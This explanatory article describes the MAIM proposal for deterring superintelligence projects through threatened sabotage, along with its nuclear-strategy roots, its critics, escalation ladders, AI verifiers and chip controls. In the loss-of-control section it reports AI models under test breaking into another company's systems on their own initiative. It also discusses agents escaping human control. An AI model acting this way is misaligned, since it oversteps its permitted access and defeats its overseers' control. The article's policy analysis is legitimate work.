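# Mutual assured AI malfunction: deterring superintelligence projects by threatening sabotage

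## The proposal, its authors and the ideas it borrows from nuclear strategy

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a theory of how rival states might deter one another from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to the theory, any state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on datacentres, and this gives it a reason not to try. Rivals would act because they fear both that the state might use its superintelligence against them and that it might lose control of it and endanger everyone. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

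### The paper and its authors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the term "mutual assured AI malfunction". The paper was public by 6 March 2025. It has a standard version and a longer "expert version" for people who work on policy, which Hendrycks and colleagues posted on 7 March and revised on 14 April.

MAIM is the deterrence part of a strategy that also includes nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI chips, models and know-how away from terrorists and small hostile states. Competitiveness means strengthening a country through AI without making a bid for dominance. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists four competitiveness measures: bringing AI into the armed forces, making AI chips at home in case China invades Taiwan, writing laws for AI agents, and softening the economic shock of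 automation to keep politics stable. Deterrence and competitiveness conflict to some degree, because a government is supposed to build up its AI as fast as it can without advancing so far that it alarms its rivals.

The authors have presented MAIM both as a description of what states will do and as a recommendation. In the expert version they write that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and they insist that they are describing a dynamic, not advocating attacks. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed for general readers published in Time the week the paper was released, describes MAIM as likely to become the default. It also urges the United States to expand its capacity for cyberattack and to make clear that it will retaliate against a rival's destabilising project. Varun Krovi, who runs the Center's lobbying arm, called the paper "a call to action"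 in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*. The description needs evidence about what states will do anyway, while the recommendation also needs evidence that following it would not make things worse.

None of the three authors made a career in nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and advised Scale AI and Elon Musk's company xAI. Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011, later chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and wrote two books on AI with Henry Kissinger. He became chief executive of Relativity Space, a rocket company, in the month the paper was released. Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI at 19 and was its chief executive. The company prepares data that other companies use to train AI.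 Hendrycks has continued to defend the idea, and in September 2025 he and Khoja answered the first round of critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025).

Wang's position has changed the most. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, according to Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026), and Wang stopped running the company but kept a seat on its board. He became Meta's first chief AI officer and head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new organisation in which Mark Zuckerberg brought together the company's AI work, as Fortune (2025) reported. He still held the post in October 2026, when Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026) described how he won it. One of the three people who warned governments against a race to superintelligence now leads a corporate laboratory named after it. His new job conflicts with the paper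 less than it might seem to, because the paper is aimed at a state's bid for dominance and its authors want American companies to compete. But it does show how little the strategy requires of a company until somebody decides that its work has become such a bid.

### Punishment, denial and mutual vulnerability

Deterrence means persuading a rival that an action is not worth taking. Around 1960, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder drew the standard distinction between two kinds of deterrence. In deterrence by punishment, a state threatens to retaliate after the act, for example by bombing an invader's cities. Deterrence by denial means making the act likely to fail, as a country does when it mines its own beaches against invasion.

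A rough inequality shows where each method bites. An attempt is worth making when

$$pG > C + rH,$$

where *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *G* the gain from success, *C* the cost of trying, *r* the chance of retaliation and *H* the harm that retaliation does. Punishment works by raising *r* and *H*. Denial works by lowering *p*, and often raises *C* as well, since the attacker has to spend more to get through. If *G* is enormous, the punishment has to be enormous too. A value of *p* close enough to zero, on the other hand, cancels even a very large gain.

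Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the most extreme form of deterrence by punishment. Each side keeps enough nuclear weapons in submarines, hardened silos and aircraft to destroy an attacker with those that survive a surprise attack. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, set a numerical standard for "assured destruction". By the end of his term, he wanted US forces to be able to absorb a Soviet first strike and then kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and wreck about half of Soviet industry. When both sides can do this kind of damage, neither gains by striking first.

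The arrangement depends on each side staying vulnerable, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defences. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its enemy has 100 perfect interceptors. If the country launches all its warheads, 900 get through. But if the enemy strikes first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, its interceptors can stop the remaining 100. Because even a modest shield can be very useful against a weakened retaliation, it can look to the other side like preparation for a first strike. The obvious response is to build more missiles. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the two governments renounced nationwide missile defence and limited themselves to two sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site. They reduced the limit to one site each in 1974. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

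Hendrycks and colleagues take the treaty as a precedent. The AI counterpart of a missile shield is hardening, which means protecting a project against spying and attack, for instance by moving its datacentres underground. A state that hardened its project enough would no longer need to fear sabotage by its rivals, much as a state with a perfect missile shield would not have needed to fear retaliation.

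In other respects the proposal resembles MAD less than its name suggests. A "maiming attack", the paper's term for any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project, mainly affects *p*. It is denial carried out with offensive weapons, plus some punishment, because a wrecked datacentre costs its owner a great deal of money. The threat is in one way easier to believe than nuclear retaliation, because a government that disables a rival's project removes the danger it fears. A government whose cities have already been destroyed gains little by retaliating, and Cold War strategists worried for decades about whether anyone would believe a promise to do so. Timing is much harder for a maiming attack, though, because it has to come before the project succeeds, while nuclear retaliation can come after the attack it answers. Planners must therefore know roughly when the project will succeed.

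MAD also took longer to develop than the op-ed in Time suggests. In the op-ed's account, the American monopoly lasted roughly four years, until Soviet scientists reached parity and MAD took hold. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, but a single test did not bring parity. It was the 1960s before Soviet commanders could count on devastating the United States after absorbing a first strike, and the Cuban missile crisis occurred in the intervening years. If AI follows the same course, a stable standoff will arrive only after a long and dangerous period without one.

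### Misuse, loss of control and the prize reading

Two different kinds of fear motivate MAIM. The first is misuse, in which people who control an AI use it to harm others, as when a terrorist group gets a model's expert help in engineering a virus. States can misuse AI too. The most extreme case is what the authors call a strategic monopoly, in which one state dominates all others and can cancel out their nuclear deterrents.

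Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In a small example from July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models in an environment it believed to be isolated. CBS News recounted in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* that AI under test there broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own initiative. OpenAI had lost the ability to direct its systems but could still shut them down. With superintelligence, the fear is that the people in charge would lose both abilities, and that the state that built the system would be among the victims.

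A government's response to a warning about powerful AI depends partly on whether it fears misuse by a rival or loss of control. Officials who think only of misuse by a rival easily conclude that anything so powerful is worth getting first, since the obvious remedy for a weapon in the wrong hands is to have it in one's own. This conclusion appeals much less to officials who believe that whoever gets there first may be the first to lose control. The original Manhattan Project is a precedent for trying to get there first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that raised the possibility of a German atomic bomb, and the American government went on to build the first one itself, though Germany never came close to having one.

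### The strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues present their plan as a replacement for three others. One is a hands-off strategy, which they also call "YOLO". Under it, the government would require no safety tests of AI developers, companies could sell advanced chips to any buyer, including China, and developers would keep publishing the weights of their best models (the trained numbers that anyone can use to run a model). Supporters say that rules would slow American companies down and hand the lead to China, and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the strategy gives terrorists and rival states capabilities that a security policy should keep from them. They are right that it is inconsistent, because selling China the best chips works against the goal of staying ahead of it. But the strategy they criticise is to some extent a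 combination of separate views, since one can favour open models and also want controls on chips. Schmidt himself had called for American investment in open-source AI two months earlier, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*.

Under a voluntary moratorium, developers would stop at once or when tests reveal a dangerous capability such as skilled hacking. The authors think this is naive because armed forces want exactly those capabilities. They add that without a way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on. Experience gives them some support. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. The authors'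 objection applies to promises that nobody can verify, but much less to a halt that inspectors could check. Advocates of restraint have since turned towards verification. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development, CBS News reported.

The authors give most of their attention to the monopoly strategy, probably because it had the most support in Washington. Under this strategy, a single project would secure exclusive control of advanced AI. Few policymakers were interested in the cooperative version, an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, backed the national version. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that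 Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and acquire it. All 12 members of the Commission approved the report, which they submitted on 19 November 2024. They proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and datacentre companies, and a "DX Rating" for items the project needs. This rating is the top priority in a system that obliges suppliers to fill certain government orders ahead of others.

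Hendrycks and colleagues describe the Commission's project as sending AI chips to a compound in the American desert, staffed by top researchers, with the stated goal of building superintelligence to gain a strategic monopoly. The Commission's recommendation mentions neither a compound nor a monopoly, and it reads more like an industrial policy run through existing companies. The word "superintelligence" is a fairer description. The Commission wrote "AGI", but defined it as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by superintelligence.

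The compound more closely resembles the secure site described in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He extrapolated the growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms, and judged it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Huge numbers of copies could then make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less, and superintelligence would follow. He thought superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that no start-up could be trusted to guard it against Chinese spies. He therefore expected the US government to take over its development by 2027 or 2028 and the core researchers to move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner took loss of control seriously and treated it as a reason for speed, because only a country with a comfortable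 lead could use some of that time to work on safety.

Such plans suited the political mood. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, and Nolan reported that in the weeks around the paper's release the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, declared the country "at the start of a new Manhattan Project". Hendrycks and colleagues' main objection is that a national project assumes rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". They argue that a large site would be visible from space and open to attack, and that China would have strong reason to act before the project finished. They agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could be decisive. He hopes that a long enough lead will make the United States safe, but they expect the lead itself to provoke an attack.

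## The authors' case: why states would threaten to sabotage superintelligence projects

Hendrycks and colleagues expect an American lead to provoke an attack because a rival government stands to lose whether or not the builder of a superintelligence keeps control of it. Since neither outcome is acceptable to the rival, it has reason to stop the project before finding out which will happen. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described the dilemma in much the same way.

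### Two ways for a rival to lose

In symbols, sabotage is worth a rival's while when

$$s\,t\,[qD + (1-q)L] > K.$$

Here *t* is the chance that the project would produce superintelligence, *q* is the chance that its builder would then keep control, *D* is the rival's loss if the builder dominates it, and *L* is the rival's loss if nobody controls the system. *s* is the chance that sabotage works, and *K* is the rival's loss from carrying out the sabotage, including from any retaliation by the victim.

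When *D* and *L* are both enormous, *q* hardly matters. If both are 100, the bracket equals 100 whether the builder is certain to keep control or certain to lose it. Officials who disagree completely about how hard it is to control AI can therefore agree about sabotage. Hendrycks announced the paper on the online forum LessWrong in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025). One reader there thought the plan's big selling point was that a government needs to believe only that artificial superintelligence (ASI) is possible.

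If an ally rates the harm of domination by a friendly power at only 10, and the builder has a 90% chance of keeping control, the bracketed term falls to 19. If that chance is 50%, the term is 55. An ally's position therefore depends mostly on how likely it thinks loss of control is. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be gravely concerned by a reckless project, but this holds only for allies that take loss of control seriously.

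The case for a very large *D* starts with what a state could do if it alone had superhuman scientists and engineers. It might invent weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, such as an effective missile shield. Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on speed than on any particular weapon, because such a state could keep developing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else. Promises of good behaviour would not help much, and they point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Hendrycks conceded in the launch post that a real monopoly on power probably requires defeating mutual assured destruction, which he called "a high bar".

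Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of the paper, observed that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a lead of a few months could become a large one if the leader starts what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AIs do all the research and design the next generation without humans. Research would then run at machine speed, and the leader could reach superintelligence before its rivals caught up. They also see the greatest risk of losing control in this recursion, since humans would oversee very little of it. A rival can therefore watch for the recursion, which might produce either a hostile superintelligence or an uncontrolled one, and does not need a separate warning sign for each.

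The value of *t* is more doubtful. Another LessWrong reader objected that no rational government would go to war over "a possibility of a maybe", and that China would do better to put more resources into its own laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that a state cannot base its security on the hope that they are all wrong. That is a good reason for a government to pay attention, but whether it is reason enough to attack depends on *K*, which could be very high between nuclear powers.

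The authors think that *s* is high, at least for now. The most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in datacentres so large and hot that they are hard to hide. Security at most laboratories is lax. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. The authors conclude that a government that knows this will not attempt such a project, because it will expect to spend a fortune on something its rivals then disable. Critics dispute this conclusion because a threatened state might race harder, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether rivals could see the danger in time.

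The historical evidence is mixed for the premise that rivals "will not sit idly by", as the launch post puts it. One LessWrong reader wondered why the superpowers had never sabotaged each other's nuclear programmes. The United States considered attacking China's programme before the first Chinese test in 1964 but decided against it, and the Soviet Union considered an attack in 1969. But Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and Iran's programme has suffered years of sabotage. In these cases, a stronger state sabotaged one that had no nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that superintelligence is different in degree, because a state can endure the harm of a rival getting the bomb but could not endure a rival getting superintelligence.

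### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a list of hostile steps, ordered from mildest to most serious, that each side can recognise. The American strategist Herman Kahn drew up one with 44 rungs for the Cold War in 1965. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one with five. The lowest is espionage, in which a state finds out what its rival is building. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers secretly make the project go wrong. Above that are overt cyberattacks, which disrupt the project in a way its owner can see, and then physical strikes on datacentres. At the top are broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI or begins to climb the existing ladders for conventional and nuclear war.

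The authors hope that states won't escalate very far. They write that physical attacks are "likely unnecessary", and they want governments to get better at cyberattacks so that they have an alternative to missiles. One LessWrong commenter doubted that this would be enough, arguing that a cyberattack can disable a datacentre for days or weeks at most and that there are dozens of large sites. If so, cyberattacks will delay a project only briefly, and a frightened government will soon consider physical attacks.

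The rungs of the escalation ladder also differ in how clearly they warn the other side. A strike on a datacentre makes it obvious that someone objects to the work done there. Covert sabotage works best when the victim blames a bug, but then the victim learns nothing about what the attacker won't tolerate. The quietest and safest kind of attack is therefore of little use as a warning, so the theory needs governments to disclose in advance, at least in general terms, that they would carry out such sabotage.

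Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, had already proposed in *Time* in 2023 that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". One reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* found the two proposals fairly similar in the abstract, but thought MAIM's escalation ladder would make more sense to national security officials because Yudkowsky had not mentioned any intermediate steps. Yudkowsky also wanted airstrikes to enforce an international agreement to stop, even against countries outside it, whereas MAIM requires no agreement because each state acts on its own judgement of the danger.

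### Why the authors expect hardening to fail

A LessWrong reader thought that any state that understood the escalation ladder and wanted to be first would protect its datacentre from sabotage by burying it deep underground and cutting it off from outside networks. Hendrycks and colleagues had considered this, and estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary datacentre. They put the cost of the whole project at several hundred billion dollars, some of which would otherwise have been spent on chips.

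Time is a more serious obstacle than money. The United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence, so a government convinced that its survival was at stake could find the money. But if an ordinary site takes two years to build, a buried one takes six to ten. Rivals that build on the surface would move ahead in the meantime, and they could also sabotage the site during construction or threaten something else its owner values. Cooling the machines would be difficult, as would replacing the chips, which go out of date within a few years. The site would also still be vulnerable to disloyal employees.

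The authors think keeping out spies would be nearly as hard. Hendrycks observes in his launch post that many researchers at American laboratories have backgrounds and family in rival countries, and that many others would fail to get a security clearance. He recommends aiming for security that can stop terrorists and insiders, and regards security against a superpower as "remarkably daunting" and much less important. This suits the theory, which requires each superpower to be able to sabotage the other's projects. But recruiting insiders is one of the methods on the ladder's second rung, so a laboratory that protects itself well against insiders closes off some of the sabotage that is supposed to deter it.

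A recent test of hardening came in June 2025, when the United States bombed Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, deep inside a mountain. The depth did not prevent the attack, but it meant the United States had to use its heaviest conventional bombs, which few other countries could match. Hardening may therefore protect some states more than others, since a buried American datacentre would be harder for China to destroy than a buried Chinese one would be for the United States. This inequality could matter more than the average cost of hardening, because the arrangement depends on mutual vulnerability.

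Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that hardening an AI project can provoke rivals. In their view, a state that ignores its rivals' demands for transparency and starts to fortify its project has given "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions, and the rivals may then justifiably consider sterner measures. But an honest government also has reasons to fortify, since Hendrycks and Khoja want it to protect its models from theft. Rivals would therefore have to judge motive from the degree of protection, accepting defenses strong enough to stop a criminal gang but objecting to defenses strong enough to stop an army.

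### Keeping the standoff stable

States inclined to threaten each other's projects might still attack too early, hit the wrong building, or mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to prevent these errors, modeled on the rules and habits that the superpowers worked out for nuclear weapons.

The most basic measure is to make the escalation ladder clear. Each side should know roughly what the other would do and in what order, so that it can recognise a cyberattack on a datacentre as a protest about AI and not as preparation for an invasion. Governments must also know that their rivals know this, because a threat only deters those who have heard it. This needs few resources and no treaty. But governments rarely discuss covert operations in advance, and a state that describes its capabilities too exactly helps its rivals defend against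 them.

The authors also propose building large datacentres in remote places, as the superpowers did with many of their missile silos during the Cold War, so that a strike would kill as few people as possible. A state that loses few people is under less pressure to retaliate. But fewer deaths would also make a strike easier to order. This partly helps the theory by making the threat more believable, but it also removes one reason for a president to hesitate.

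Inspections could reduce the risk of sabotaging the wrong datacentre. Most datacentres run ordinary services for businesses and consumers, and from the outside they may look much like one that is conducting a recursion. A government that can threaten a rival's project can demand to inspect it, rather than rely on spies alone. The authors compare this to the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, whose members let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. A sceptic on LessWrong asked, "American inspectors at DeepSeek? Chinese inspectors at OpenAI and its half-dozen rivals?" Another commenter replied that START I, the 1991 treaty in which Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals, had provided for about a dozen types of inspection, with each side visiting the other's sites.

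Human inspectors can remember and copy what they see, which matters more for AI than for missiles because a laboratory's code is worth stealing. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest AI verifiers. A verifier would operate inside the facility, examine the code and the commands that the machines run, and report only whether the project complies with the agreed limits. In the launch post, Hendrycks describes this output as a "single-bit" signal, meaning yes or no. One such answer a day reveals at most 365 bits a year, while a model with a trillion trained numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits. The inspected state could therefore hardly lose its secrets through this channel.

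The inspected state might lose its secrets in other ways, and it would want to be sure that the verification software had no hidden channel. The inspecting state would want to be sure that nobody had tampered with the software or was feeding it false information. The authors call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible", and Hendrycks has urged researchers to pursue it aggressively.

Joint off-switches go further than inspection. Rival governments would share the means to shut down an AI project, so a state that saw a violation could halt the work without attacking anything. Each party would have to be able to stop the project alone, because a violator would refuse to consent. This asks a lot of a government, since an adversary could also shut down its machines during an unrelated crisis. A state might accept such a switch for a research project but would surely refuse it for the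 AI that runs its armed forces or power grid. The two kinds of work would therefore have to run on separate machines, and inspectors would have to confirm the separation.

These measures vary in how much cooperation they need. A government can move its datacentres and announce its escalation ladder by itself. Inspections require consent, verifiers require technology that does not yet work well enough, and joint off-switches require both. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, writing that "more minimal forms" of MAIM can do without new treaties, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. If they are right, the forms that states can adopt immediately are less stable.

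### A slow way out

Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to be temporary, and they leave open the possibility of building superintelligence later. They hope a period without a race would let states grow rich from ordinary AI and become less suspicious of each other. If humanity then chose to attempt an intelligence recursion, it could do so slowly, under the supervision of several states, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits.

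This plan addresses both halves of the original dilemma. When several governments supervise the project and share what it produces, no single one can use it to dominate the rest. When nobody is racing, the researchers can stop and investigate whenever a system behaves strangely, which ought to reduce the risk of losing control if time and care can solve that problem. One LessWrong commenter thought the plan failed on this point because superintelligence ends human rule whoever builds it, so the winner of a race between China and America is "just some AI". A cautious international project would then get the same result later. The authors could reply that the extra time is still worth having, and that a supervised project can at least decide not to proceed.

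The harder question is how states that trust each other so little that they are preparing to sabotage each other's laboratories could come to jointly run the most powerful technology in history. The paper's answer is verification, which states accept at first under threat and later, perhaps, because they find it useful. Nuclear arms control followed a similar path. The superpowers checked their first agreements, in 1972, mainly with their own satellites, and did not let each other's inspectors in regularly until 15 years later, under a treaty on medium-range missiles. The paper expects AI to change much faster than missiles did, so its proposal requires faster diplomacy too.

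### From sabotage to the threat of sabotage

The wording of the case has changed since the launch. The executive summary that Hendrycks posted in March 2025 predicted that states seeking to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". By the April revision of the expert version, they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The later wording describes states threatening sabotage rather than carrying it out, and it covers fewer targets, since not every competing project is destabilising.

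The new wording is better because a deterrent succeeds when nobody has to use it, and a theory in which states simply sabotage one another describes a low-level war. Some people who encountered MAIM early did understand it that way. The host of a Lawfare podcast introduced it as a regime in which great powers "might sabotage each other's AI advances". The April text seems to clarify the original idea, which included both threatened and actual sabotage, rather than retreat from it. The op-ed in Time had already said in launch week that rivals "might turn to threatening sabotage", and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter had covered both possibilities with "threaten or employ".

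Hendrycks and Khoja made a larger change in September 2025, when they described MAIM as preemption. Wildeford and Delaney had argued that MAIM lacks things that made nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and a way to tell who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM needs neither. In their account, a state disables a project because it sees the project as an imminent threat, whether or not anyone has attacked that state, and the risk of sabotage discourages a bid for superintelligence even if the saboteur remains anonymous. They treat the comparison with mutual assured destruction as a teaching aid and see a closer parallel in American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

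This is a reasonable reading of the original argument, which always relied mainly on denial, but it fits the original language less well. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had written of a "retaliatory response", and the launch summary described MAIM as similar to mutual assured destruction, in that a grab for monopoly "would invite a debilitating response". One can reconcile the two by treating the bid for dominance as the offence and the sabotage as the retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this when they argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. They were answering Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues, who had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think that description fits the bid for total power, and they regard sabotage as self-defence.

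That defence relies partly on the word "preemption". Strategists usually use it for a strike against an attack that is about to happen, and "prevention" for a strike against a danger that may grow later. Many governments accept preemption as lawful self-defence, but few accept prevention. The March summary used the word "preventively". The US bombing of Iran, which had no nuclear weapon at the time, was also prevention by the usual definition. Stopping an AI project while that is still possible would probably be prevention too, unless a recursion were already under way and close to success.

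Their claim about attribution is only partly right. Sabotage can make a project fail whether or not the rival knows who did it. But Hendrycks and Khoja also write that when other communication has broken down, states can use early escalations to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival cannot understand that warning, or negotiate an end to the attacks, if it does not know who attacked it or that it was attacked at all. Anonymous sabotage can deny a state superintelligence for a while, but the path to agreements that they describe requires attackers who are willing to be identified.

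The September essay also lowers the standard of success. Abecassis, another critic, had argued that losing a project would not be a serious enough loss to deter a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop such a state, since the threat would push it towards less risky methods and force it to spend on protection what it could have spent on research. They ask only that MAIM hold off dangerous projects "for some years", until states can move to arrangements that they can verify. The essay does not mention supervised recursion, which was supposed to be the final stage in the paper. It ends instead with a verified agreement, and leaves open what that agreement would eventually permit.

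### Description or recommendation

The authors deny that they advocate attacks, which is fair up to a point. One can want governments to be able to sabotage a superintelligence project while hoping that they never do, just as one can favour keeping a nuclear deterrent without favouring nuclear war. But the denial does not extend to threats. A threat is credible only if the state making it has the means to carry it out and seems willing to use them, and the authors recommend that states acquire the means and make their willingness known.

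Their supporters have been less careful to separate prediction from recommendation. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety told readers that "policymakers must put this strategy into action", which implies that they might not otherwise do so. The editor who selected the launch post for LessWrong's front page admired its candour but was unhappy that it kept presenting what the authors wanted as "inevitable to happen" while also arguing that it was a good idea. He thought the post was too much of an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that *Situational Awareness* had followed the same pattern while recommending the opposite.

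There is some evidence against the description. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter passed on a point from the journalist Robert Wright: if AI is advancing as fast as the authors believe, a rational adversary of the United States should already have started sabotaging American projects. The reader asked whether the apparent lack of attacks meant that these adversaries preferred to steal the results. It might, but it might also mean that they do not take superintelligence seriously, that they are waiting for a recursion to begin, or that some of their sabotage has succeeded without anybody noticing. The theory is compatible with most of these explanations, which makes it hard to test from the outside. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the more modest observation that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. That is probably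 true, and it shows that states will have the option of sabotage, but not that a head of government would use it against a nuclear power.

The expert version treats MAIM as the default regime, which states are in whether they like it or not. By September, Hendrycks and Khoja were instead describing the default as "unstructured preemption" and MAIM as what states get if they add escalation ladders, communication and verification. They predict that superintelligence projects will tempt rivals to attack them, and recommend MAIM as a way to make that temptation less dangerous. This makes the theory easier to defend against critics who predict miscalculation and war, since Hendrycks and Khoja can agree with the prediction and attribute the danger to the race. But it gives up the original paper's most attractive claim, that stability needs no lengthy negotiation and states have only to recognise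 the situation they are in.

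## How the strategy combines terrorists, rival states and uncontrolled AI

Deterrence between superpowers does little to stop a terrorist with a stolen model, or to prevent humans from gradually losing control of an AI. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore combine deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. They list the dangers in a table and assign each to one of the three.

| Danger | What happens | Response |
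|---|---|---|
| Superweapons | A rival state uses AI to invent weapons that cancel other states' deterrents | Deterrence |
| Loss of control in a recursion | AIs design their successors too fast for humans to supervise | Deterrence |
| Terrorism | A small group uses AI to engineer a virus or attack a power grid | Nonproliferation |
| Unleashed agents | Somebody deliberately sets a capable AI loose on the internet | Nonproliferation |
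| Erosion of control | People hand decisions to AI bit by bit until they cannot take them back | Competitiveness |

Loss of control takes up three of the five rows, each with a different remedy, which makes some sense because the causes differ. A government starts a recursion on purpose in a large facility, which a rival can threaten. A single reckless or malicious person can unleash an agent if they have access to a strong enough model, so the remedy is to keep the model away from such people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the paper in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thought that even one such agent could be impossible to remove without economic costs that nobody would accept.

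Erosion of control differs from the other threats because, as Mowshowitz describes it, people give up control voluntarily, since anyone who does not use AI to the full becomes uncompetitive. The control they keep may be only nominal. An officer who has two seconds to approve each target that a drone swarm selects is formally in charge but can't exercise any judgement. The strategy's remedy is competitiveness, which is strange because competition causes the problem, and one of the proposed measures, bringing AI into the armed forces, could well make it worse. The proposed law for AI agents is more helpful. It would give them a duty of reasonable care to the public, a duty to the person they work for and a duty not to lie. Mowshowitz noticed that the strategy leaves open who would pay when an agent causes harm. It also offers little for dealing with an agent that has escaped human control,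 beyond encouraging other AIs not to do business with it.

### Intent and capabilities

The rule behind the table is to constrain the intent of superpowers and the capabilities of rogue actors. The United States cannot take away China's engineers, power stations and chip factories, but it can give Chinese leaders a reason not to use them for a recursion. Threats can deter those leaders because they have an economy and cities to lose, and the United States knows where to find them.

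Terrorists may have nothing that a government can usefully threaten. Incompetence holds them back more often than threats do. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, and wanted to kill large numbers of people. It also tried to make biological weapons but failed. Threats of retaliation (*r* and *H* in the first inequality in this account) would hardly have moved the cult, but its low chance of success (*p*) saved many lives. An AI that helped such a group overcome its failures would remove that protection.

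A LessWrong critic objected in *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* that groups like Aum are the rarest kind of terrorist. Many states use armed groups as proxies for deniable attacks, so they have an interest in disarming only the terrorists who threaten them. This objection is good for cyberattacks, where a sponsor can choose the target and expect most of the damage to stay there. It is weaker for engineered viruses, because a pandemic would reach the sponsor's own population. States probably do share an interest in preventing anyone from being able to engineer a pandemic, and the strategy is most convincing on that point.

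North Korea fits neither half of the rule. The strategy treats a small hostile state as a rogue actor whose capabilities others should limit, but North Korea already has nuclear weapons and could retaliate. Mowshowitz points out that it acquired them by betting, correctly, that nobody would escalate far enough to stop it.

Nonproliferation also helps deterrence. According to Mowshowitz, mutual restraint makes sense only if few actors are at the frontier. Two powers form one pair, but ten form 45, and each pair needs its own understanding about red lines and inspections. A single participant that does not respond to threats could undo the restraint of all the others.

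### Chips, weights and safeguards

The nonproliferation plan has three layers, each modelled on controls for weapons of mass destruction. Under the first, compute security, governments would treat advanced AI chips somewhat like uranium, recording who owns them, monitoring shipments and looking for smugglers. Some of the checks could be built into the hardware. A chip could show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a trusted server. Signals cross optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so an answer that comes back within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler could fake a quick answer only by extracting the secret key that the chip uses to sign it. Other proposals would limit which chips can connect to one another, or make a chip stop working when someone tampers with it. Mowshowitz thought that adding location checks was feasible, and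 complained that nobody had done it.

The second layer is information security, which means protecting model weights the way governments protect classified intelligence. The trillion-number model from the previous section takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Once the file has been copied, a government can't take it back the way it can seize a smuggled chip.

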